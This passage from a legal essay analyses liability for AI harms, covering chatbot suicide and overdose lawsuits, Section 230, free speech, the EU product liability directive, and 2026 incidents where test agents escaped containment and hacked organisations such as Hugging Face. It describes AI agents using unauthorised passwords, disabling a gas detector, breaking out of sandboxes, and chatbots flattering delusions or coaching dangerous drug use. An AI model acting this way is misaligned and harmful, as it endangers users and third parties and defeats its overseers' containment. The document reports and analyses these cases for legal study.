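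Ramakrishnan would apply the same reasoning to AI. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, the jury could find the developer negligent without any other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. He suggests that a model's behaviour could count as a malfunction if it would be a crime or an intentional tort when done by a human, if it violates clear expectations of safety, or if it goes against what the developer intended.

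The warehouse agent fails all of these tests. It used a password it had no permission to use, turned off a gas detector, and did what its developer had counted as a failure in testing. The families could therefore get their case to a jury without an expert on how the developer trained the model. They would still have to prove that the malfunction caused the deaths, but there is little doubt that it did.

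The most serious objection is that the barrel rule works because barrels hardly ever fall out of windows if people are careful, whereas even a careful developer may be unable to stop an AI agent from sometimes doing something terrible. In the malfunction case, the behaviour appeared in 1.5 percent of trials, and a jury cannot tell from that figure alone whether the developer was careless or nobody knew how to do better. If juries infer carelessness anyway, developers will often pay without being at fault, which is the strict liability that Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. He admits that his doctrine would move negligence closer to strict liability. He replies that a jury may draw the inference but need not, and that the developer can present evidence of its precautions, though this may not reassure a company whose agent has killed two people.

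It is also unclear whose carelessness a court should infer from the agent's behaviour. The developer trained the model, but the deployer gave the agent its tools and left out the approval step. Courts traditionally required the defendant to have had control of the thing that caused the accident, and here two companies shared control. The families can cite the deployer's decision to ignore the advice, but that is ordinary evidence of breach, and with it they hardly need the doctrine.

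The misuse case shows that the definition of a malfunction matters too. The model wrote what looked like the plot of a novel. A human writer fooled in the same way would probably have committed no crime, so under the first test the model did not malfunction. But it did under the last test, because the developer had trained it to refuse such requests. Ramakrishnan is willing to let judges work out the definition over time, as they did with defective products. This is a reasonable way to develop the law, although the first few families to sue would have to pay lawyers before the definition was settled.

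Civil suits, like prosecutions, can discourage testing, because a developer's own results may be the best evidence against it. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to negligence law would solve this problem. The malfunction doctrine would reduce the advantage of not testing, because a company that had done no tests would still have to face the jury and would have little to say in its defence. But companies would still have an incentive to keep quiet about anything they did find, which is one reason he wants government bodies or independent experts to check how developers investigate these risks before anyone is hurt.

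## Product liability and the chatbot death cases

In a negligence suit, the victim's family has to prove that a company was careless, but in a product liability suit they can win by proving that it sold a defective product. The modern American rule comes from a 1963 California case about William Greenman, who was using a power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him in the head. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was liable if the tool was defective, even if Greenman could not prove carelessness. Most other states soon adopted this rule, a form of strict liability.

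This could help the families in the malfunction case because they would not have to find out how the developer trained its model. But they would still have to prove a defect, and the companies would deny that they had sold a product at all.

### What makes a product defective

If one ladder in ten thousand leaves the factory with a cracked rung, it has a manufacturing defect. This kind of defect matters little for software, since every copy is the same. If all the ladders tip over because their feet are too narrow, they have a design defect. A metal ladder may also be defective for what lawyers call a failure to warn, if it has no label telling electricians to keep it away from power lines.

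American courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. A phone that catches fire in someone's pocket fails this test, and jurors can decide that without an engineer's testimony. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. The victim usually has to point to a safer design that the company could reasonably have used, such as a $10 guard on a lawnmower. The risk-utility test is close to the Hand formula for negligence, and many lawyers doubt that it differs much from negligence in practice.

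States use different tests. Florida's highest court prefers the consumer expectations test, while Ohio uses a risk-utility test, which weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and generally requires a feasible alternative design. California lets victims use either test. If they choose risk-utility and show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

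The warehouse in the malfunction case is in California, so the families could use both tests. They would argue that nobody who buys a program to save electricity expects it to switch off a gas detector. The companies would reply that AI agents are too new for ordinary people to have settled expectations, and a California judge might agree. The companies would then have to prove that an agent without a built-in approval step was worth the risk, when the deployer left the step out only because its customers found the prompts annoying.

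The claim for failure to warn is strong against the deployer, which never told the warehouse manager what it had read. It is weaker against the developer, which published the figure of 6 in 400 and recommended human approval. But a warning does not always excuse a dangerous design. A company that makes circular saws can't replace the blade guard with a warning sticker. The families would argue that the developer similarly offered advice in place of a safer design.

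### Whether a chatbot is a product

Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have usually refused to apply them to words and ideas. Two people needed liver transplants after they consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, then picked and ate wild mushrooms. They sued the publisher, and in 1991 a federal appeals court in California held that it was not strictly liable, because the information in a book is not a product. Courts had treated aeronautical charts as products in earlier cases, but the court considered those cases different because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass.

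A chatbot's answer about mushrooms looks a lot like the encyclopedia, but the warehouse agent looks more like a machine because it harmed the technicians by operating a safety controller, not by giving anyone information. A court could therefore treat the agent as a product even if it decided that a chatbot's answers were not.

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had spent months talking to Character.ai chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*, and he believed he had fallen in love with one of them. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with it. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, so she had to take Garcia's allegations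 as true.

Conway ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product where Garcia's claims arose from its defects, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and pausing to type. Conway accepted that conversations might be what ultimately harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app distracted him. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not any idea it conveyed.

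This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot's manner of speaking, which consists of the words it produces. A lawyer can also turn almost any complaint about an answer into a complaint about the training that led to it. If courts always accept complaints about training, the exception for ideas and expressions will mean very little. If they never accept them, companies will be strictly liable for a missing age check but not for the chatbot itself.

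Conway also allowed the claims against Google to go ahead, although Google did not sell the app. A company that supplies a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the company took a substantial part in building the component into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Character.ai's model was first built at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. In the malfunction case, the developer's model is a component of the deployer's agent. The families could argue that the model was already defective when it left the developer because it tended to use stray passwords, so they would not need to show that the developer helped build the agent.

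Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others proceed on the allegations alone. No jury ever heard the evidence. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE. Google and Character.ai then agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a blog post on the decision, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

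OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT is a product. In California it calls ChatGPT a software-based service, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The widow in the misuse case would have an additional problem, because Ohio's product liability statute defines a product as tangible personal property. A chatbot subscription does not fit that definition well, so she might have to rely on negligence alone.

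### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the American suits over deaths linked to ChatGPT are in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) gave them the collective title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and one judge now handles the stages before trial so that OpenAI doesn't face the same document demands in several counties. The suits mainly concern GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that critics said was too eager to please. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases at the start of February. Swift (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers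 had told the judge to expect 50 or more.

Most of the death cases are about suicide. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who died that April at 16. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called theirs the first suit of its kind against the company. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it that he was thinking about suicide. His father says in CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* that Adam mentioned suicide some 250 to 270 times over seven months and that ChatGPT mentioned it about 1,300 times. The parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and helped him plan his suicide.

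OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. As Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company says Adam broke its terms of service, which forbid users from seeking advice about suicide. It also says he first had suicidal thoughts at 11, long before he used ChatGPT, and told the chatbot that people close to him ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

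Misuse is a defence in product liability, but it usually works only when the company could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. A chair maker has to expect people to stand on its chairs, even if the instructions forbid it. OpenAI's rule against asking about suicide suggests that it foresaw such questions. Its argument about Adam's earlier history is more serious because it concerns causation. His parents would have to persuade a jury that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently, and OpenAI would show that jury months of his private messages.

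The overdose cases are more like ordinary claims about a dangerous instruction. Sam Nelson, 19, died in May 2025 after combining alcohol with Xanax, a prescription sedative, and kratom, a herbal product with effects like those of opioids. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) describes the suit his parents filed on May 12. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs, but began recommending doses and combinations in the confident tone of a doctor after OpenAI released GPT-4o. They also allege that it encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, and that it stored details of his drug use in its memory, which made its recommendations more personal.

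The change between versions could be the most useful fact in the case. If an earlier version of ChatGPT refused these questions and was still a popular product, the parents can present it as the safer alternative design. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the death heartbreaking and said that the version Nelson used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. The parents quote California's AB 316, which prevents OpenAI from arguing that the chatbot acted autonomously, but they must still prove that the design was defective.

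The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, base a similar argument on OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. They sued in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a 25-day plan for her to come off her seizure medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers note that the rulebook makes the ban on reproducing copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard that would have saved her. This is a clever way to prove a feasible alternative, though a model can probably recognise a request for a copyrighted novel more reliably than a dangerous medical question.

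In the third type of case, a user kills someone else. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Legal Newsline (2026) reports the allegation that ChatGPT agreed with his delusions for weeks, telling him that he was not crazy, that enemies wanted him dead, and that his mother was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in San Francisco state court, and that suit is now one of the coordinated cases. About three weeks after it was filed, Soelberg's estate brought a second suit in federal court over his suicide.

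OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit because the first, in state court, already covered the same events. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. Federal courts dismiss or pause a case in favor of a similar state case only in "exceptional" circumstances, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg pointed out that a design could cause a user to harm other people but not himself, or himself but not other people, so the state case might not settle the federal one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused either death.

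Adams's case is the real case closest to the misuse case. She had not agreed to OpenAI's terms of service, so the company can hardly blame her for breaking them. American courts have long let bystanders sue over defective products, just as a pedestrian can sue the maker of a car whose brakes fail. The greatest difference is that the man in the misuse case knew what he was doing and had to trick the model into helping him, whereas Soelberg allegedly killed because he believed what ChatGPT told him. If his estate's account is right, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the killing was his own free choice and therefore broke the chain of causation.

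Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing plaintiffs, announced three new suits on October 16, 2026, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegation that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he did so, and that it alerted nobody. As of early December 2026, apparently no jury had reached a verdict in any chatbot death case against OpenAI.

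### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, has protected internet companies from many lawsuits. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Facebook. The protection does not apply when the company itself is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

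To be protected by Section 230, a chatbot company would have to argue that its model only passes on what others wrote, either in the training data or in the user's messages. This might work when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. The argument does not fit the misuse case, in which the user supplied a street, working hours and a heart condition, and the model turned them into a murder plan that no one had written before. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected. The law's two original sponsors have said much the same. However, justices' remarks at hearings are not rulings, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida did not address Section 230 in Garcia's case.

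Judges have also narrowed the immunity even for social media companies, which do carry other people's posts. In November 2025 a California state judge again rejected the companies' Section 230 arguments in cases about harm to young users' mental health and sent three of the cases to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). The plaintiffs in such cases object to the apps' design, not particular posts. If that defeats the immunity for Instagram, chatbot companies are even less likely to get it. The immunity would be irrelevant in the malfunction case, because nobody is suing over something the agent published.

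### The First Amendment and the murder manual

Free speech is the harder defence for plaintiffs to overcome. The defendants in Garcia's case argued that users have a constitutional right to receive what a chatbot writes, and that courts had repeatedly dismissed suits against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an article from the conservative think tank AEI, quotes that passage and says extensive precedent supports it. In those older cases, grieving parents sued over films, songs and video games, and nearly always lost.

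Judge Conway agreed that Character.ai could rely on its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had compared its chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a model express anything. She quoted an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI tool. Conway could have revisited the question later, but the case settled first.

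AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises the ruling, and it seems right that chatbot output can be speech. People read a chatbot's answers to learn and to be entertained, and a government that banned chatbots from criticising the president would plainly be interfering with free speech. But speech can still lead to liability. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, notes in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the Constitution does not protect all speech and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

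*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* is the best example of speech that led to liability for murder. A man hired James Perry to kill his former wife and their disabled eight-year-old son in Maryland so that he could get the boy's settlement money from a medical accident. Perry killed both of them and the boy's nurse in 1993. He had bought *Hit Man*, Paladin's manual for contract killers, and closely followed many of its instructions, including how to alter his gun. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding the murders.

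Paladin relied on the rule that the government may not punish general advocacy of violence, only incitement to violence that is imminent and likely. The trial judge accepted this and dismissed the case. In 1997 the appeals court reversed, holding that detailed instructions for murder, given with the intention of helping murderers, are not general advocacy. Paladin had conceded that intention for the purposes of its motion. In 1999 it stopped selling the book and settled for several million dollars, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

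The appeals court added that a publisher might well be protected if it could merely foresee that some readers would misuse its information. Otherwise, publishers of chemistry textbooks and crime novels could be held liable. This helps the developer in the misuse case, which did not intend to help anyone commit a crime. The widow would answer that the model, unlike a book, wrote for one man about one victim. Holding chatbot companies liable will not discourage anyone from writing a textbook, but it might discourage the companies from letting their models help novelists. They would have good reason to be cautious, since the killer in this case said he was a novelist.

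She would have a better chance if she complained about the filter and the review queue instead of the plan. A judge could order a company to pay damages for a slow review queue without ruling on which ideas a chatbot may express. Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas in it helps here, though it is hard to apply in borderline cases. The First Amendment has no obvious role in the malfunction case, because turning off a fan expresses nothing, even when a program does it by sending text.

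### How a jury split the blame in a Tesla case

An American jury has already returned a large verdict over a death involving automation, though the product was a car rather than a chatbot. On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

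Her family and Angulo argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make them pay attention. They also said Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and that no car on the market at the time would have prevented the crash. McGee admitted he had been careless but said he had trusted the technology to stop the car.

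In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

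American prosecutors usually charge only the driver after such a crash, as they did with Vasquez and Riad. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* could assign most of the blame to the driver and still hold the manufacturer liable. Tesla had warned drivers to stay alert, but the jury evidently thought it should also have done more to limit how they used the system. The families in the malfunction case would make the same argument about the developer, which advised human approval but sold a model that worked without it.

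In the families' case, a jury might put most of the blame on the deployer for ignoring that advice. In Florida, Tesla did not have to pay McGee's share. But California courts generally hold each company that supplied the same defective product liable for all the harm the product caused, even if another supplier was more at fault. The families could then collect everything from the developer, which would be a large advantage over an ordinary negligence claim because the deployer has only $5 million of insurance.

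The split of blame would be different in the misuse case, because almost every jury would assign most of it to the murderer. States disagree about whether a negligent company may reduce its share by blaming a deliberate killer. Florida's highest court ruled in 1997 that it may not, in a case about a man shot in a shop's poorly guarded car park. The court thought it unfair for the shop to pay less because of a crime it should have prevented. That rule could help the plaintiffs in the Florida State University suits if their cases reach a jury.

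### The European Union's new rules

European lawmakers have settled whether software is a product, a question American courts are still arguing about. Directive 2024/2853 expressly makes software a product, including AI systems that customers download or use over the internet. The directive replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products put on the market from December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business.

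As under the old rules, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider the uses the maker could reasonably foresee and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The maker remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply a security update.

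Claims can cover death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to mental health. They can also cover damage to private property and personal data, but not to property used only for business. If the warehouse were in Rotterdam, the technicians' families could claim under the new rules, but its owner could not claim under them for spoiled stock or two days of lost income.

The most important changes concern proof. Many European countries have no equivalent of American discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents. Under the directive, a victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. *Benavides v. Tesla* illustrates why this matters. Tesla said it did not have important crash data until the plaintiffs' expert recovered it from the car's own computer.

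A court must presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When a defect is established and the harm is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If a product is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

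In Rotterdam the families would therefore have a fairly simple case. An energy-saving agent that turns off a gas detector during a leak has obviously malfunctioned. The deployer would be liable as the maker of the agent and the developer as the maker of a defective component, and the families could claim the full amount from either. Each could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The developer's 6 in 400 would make it nearly hopeless. This is much like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, except that a company could not escape liability by showing that it had taken care.

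The misuse case would remain difficult in Europe. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, which leaves room for the same dispute about output as in America. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could rely on that decision when its chatbot gives dangerous advice. A victim would reply that a chatbot, unlike a printed newspaper, is software that produces the words itself, and that the defect is in the software. No European court has decided between these arguments under the new rules. If the victim won this argument, the company could not reduce its liability by blaming the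 killer, because the directive rules out any reduction for the acts of a third party.

A directive takes effect through national law, and each of the 27 member states had until December 9 to pass its own. The German cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim usually cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. The old rules still cover products put on the market before the deadline. A chatbot released in November 2026 would stay under them unless its maker later changed it substantially, as most AI companies often do.

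In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who sue over somebody's carelessness. It would have let courts presume in some circumstances that a company's breach of duty had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters mostly to people whom product liability does not protect, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program, and to anyone who wants to sue a business that carelessly used an AI system it did not make. Those claims still depend on each country's ordinary law.

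### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a similar approach for the United States. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about safety. State attorneys general and the federal government could also sue. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could keep stricter rules. The bill was still a proposal in 2026.

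If Congress passed the bill, the widow's claim in the misuse case would no longer fail on the ground that Ohio's statute covers only tangible goods. She would still have to show that the developer could reasonably have designed a safer chatbot and that the safer design would have saved her husband. The bill also could not remove the free-speech defence, because that comes from the Constitution. It would help the technicians' families more, since they face no such defence, but they already have a good case in California.

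## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents as a test of the law

In the malfunction case, an AI agent on a lawful task enters a computer system without permission. Agents did this to real organisations several times in 2026. No injuries have been reported, so no court has had to consider a death. But prosecutors, regulators and the organisations have had to work out which laws apply when software does something that looks like a crime and no human wanted it to.

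### Who was entered and what they lost

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards removed, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, write in *AI Gone Rogue* that the agents got out on July 9 and entered Hugging Face's systems two days later. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA* reports that about 700 agents took part and that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks working full-time on the attack.

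Despite the scale of the attack, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to the kind of test they were taking, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They also read some records of search queries, according to the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

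Much of what is known about OpenAI's other incidents comes from a civil suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against the company on November 16. No court has tested his allegations. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download code. In June, agents also entered an Australian government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and this became public only in September. California says the agents took non-public data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and in some cases the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

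OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when he sued. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, because an agent can get out of its test environment without breaking into anything.

Other developers have had the same problem. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, and blamed a configuration error that had left the tests connected to the internet. Cohen and colleagues write that Anthropic found the intrusions only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its records, and that two of the three organisations had not noticed them. Google has also disclosed an incident, and Meta has said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI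 over hacking risks* (2026).

### What American computer-crime law requires

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. It protects almost any computer connected to the internet. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses such a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Other offences cover damage, which includes making a system or its data unavailable. Someone who deliberately damages a computer, and knowingly or recklessly causes a death by doing so, can go to prison for life.

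*OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the CFAA would ordinarily prohibit a person from doing what OpenAI's agents did. In the malfunction case, a person who switched off the gas detector might even face the life sentence. But a prosecutor cannot charge the agent and would have to show that somebody at the company committed the offence.

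Hugging Face had clearly not authorised the agents to enter, but it is less clear who counts in law as having accessed its computers. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, became the first appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Perplexity offers an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users, and Amazon had won a court order keeping the agent off its site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges lifted the order because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the judges read California's anti-hacking law the same way and urged courts to be careful about extending the CFAA to new technology.

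That ruling probably doesn't help OpenAI much, because OpenAI set the task and ran the test itself, with no customer directing its agents. The warehouse agent is harder to classify. The warehouse manager gave it the task, so on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning he might be the one who accessed the safety controller, which belongs to his own employer. But the result may depend on whether the user's device or the AI system communicates with the other computer, as Ropes & Gray points out in *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026). If the agent ran on the deployer's servers, a court might decide that the deployer had accessed the controller.

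A prosecutor's greatest obstacle is the word "intentionally". The 1986 Act replaced a law that said "knowingly", and Congress changed the word because it did not want to punish people who get into a computer by mistake or through carelessness. OpenAI's researchers wanted the agents to hack practice targets, but no published evidence suggests that any of them wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. Even if the researchers set up the tests carelessly, that would not make the break-in intentional on their part.

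Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI and how its case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped the lab. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but a design mistake made it crash thousands of machines. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the government had to prove that he intended to access the computers, but not that he intended the damage.

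Morris, however, intended the access, since he wrote his program to enter other people's computers. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a court allowed a CFAA claim against Porsche over a remote software update. Porsche sent the update deliberately, but it had unintended effects on a customer's car. The two cases show that a defendant can be liable for damage it did not want, but in both the defendant chose to enter the computer.

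*AI Gone Rogue* puts more weight on another part of the CFAA, which makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorization and "recklessly" cause damage. The lawyers argue that a company may be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards and tests it with some connection to the outside world. That may well be reckless in the ordinary sense, but recklessness in this offence concerns only the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional. Damage may also be hard to prove, because Hugging Face's main loss was that the agents copied data, and copying a file does not obviously damage it.

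Above the Law, a legal news site, takes the opposite view, arguing that the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face and that this intent is what matters under the statute. This is a fair description of the agents' behaviour and a good example of the fictive approach, but under present law a purpose that only the software had would not be enough to convict its developer.

### When repeated break-ins change the answer

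The case against OpenAI would be stronger if its staff had known what was happening. Bonta's complaint lists several warning signs. According to Clubic's account of the complaint, someone spotted an agent on the internet on May 26, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and a service the agents were misusing failed on July 4. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7 without closer monitoring, and the agents got out two days later.

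If these dates are right, OpenAI looks careless and perhaps reckless, but that does not show that anyone intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. A company can ignore a warning that its agents may get out without wanting them to.

The legal position would be different if an employee knew that an agent was inside somebody else's system and let it continue. A man who walks into the wrong hotel room by mistake is not a criminal trespasser, but he may become one if he realises the mistake and stays to look through the drawers. According to California, OpenAI's monitoring detected within minutes on September 20 that an agent had got out and was using an outside company's chatbot, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The facts do not show that anyone read the alert and chose to let the run continue. If someone did, a prosecutor could argue that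 the access from then on was intentional.

A harder case is a company that knows break-ins will happen but not when or where. Suppose an agent escapes and enters a stranger's computer in one of every thousand tests, and the company runs ten thousand tests a year. The company can be almost certain of several break-ins. Lawyers often say that a person intends a result if he is practically certain his act will cause it, so a prosecutor could argue that the company intends the break-ins.

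Courts would probably reject that argument. A construction firm that builds a hundred towers can be almost certain that some of its workers will die, but nobody says that it kills them intentionally. The usual explanation is that it doesn't know who will die or when, and that the work is worth doing if the firm takes proper care. An AI company that doesn't take proper care has a weaker claim to this defence, but the natural accusation is then recklessness, and the CFAA has no offence of recklessly releasing software.

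Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm to computers. Such an offence would suit these incidents much better than existing law. But lawmakers would have to word it carefully, because developers need to test their systems for dangerous abilities and could not do so if every test were a potential crime. A sensible version would punish only the failure to contain or monitor a test.

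The 2026 break-ins would matter a great deal if a later one killed someone. Involuntary manslaughter in California depends on what a reasonable person would have known, not on intent. Before 2026, a developer could plausibly say that no reasonable person expected its test agents to break into a stranger's systems. If its agents did so again next year and shut down equipment in a hospital, a jury would be unlikely to believe that claim.

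Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a safeguard, the risks they considered, and who approved it. They think this record can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness, but that is true only if the company acted on what it wrote. If the record shows that managers foresaw an escape and went ahead with the same flawed environment, it will be strong evidence for the prosecution.

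### Claims by the organisations entered

The organisations could sue without waiting for a prosecutor. The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation claim compensation, usually if the loss is at least $5,000, and the cost of investigating an attack counts towards that sum. Two weeks of a security team's time would easily cost more than that. But the organisations would have to prove a violation, which again raises the problem of intent. The Act also rules out claims under it for negligent software design, and OpenAI would surely argue that the case against it is such a claim.

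Ordinary negligence does not require intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that as such breaches become more frequent, plaintiffs may find it easier to argue that they were foreseeable. That would help later victims more than Hugging Face. A more serious difficulty for Hugging Face is that it lost mostly staff time, a purely financial loss that it could probably recover only under Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care. If a court also accepted his malfunction doctrine, it could treat the break-in itself as evidence of carelessness.

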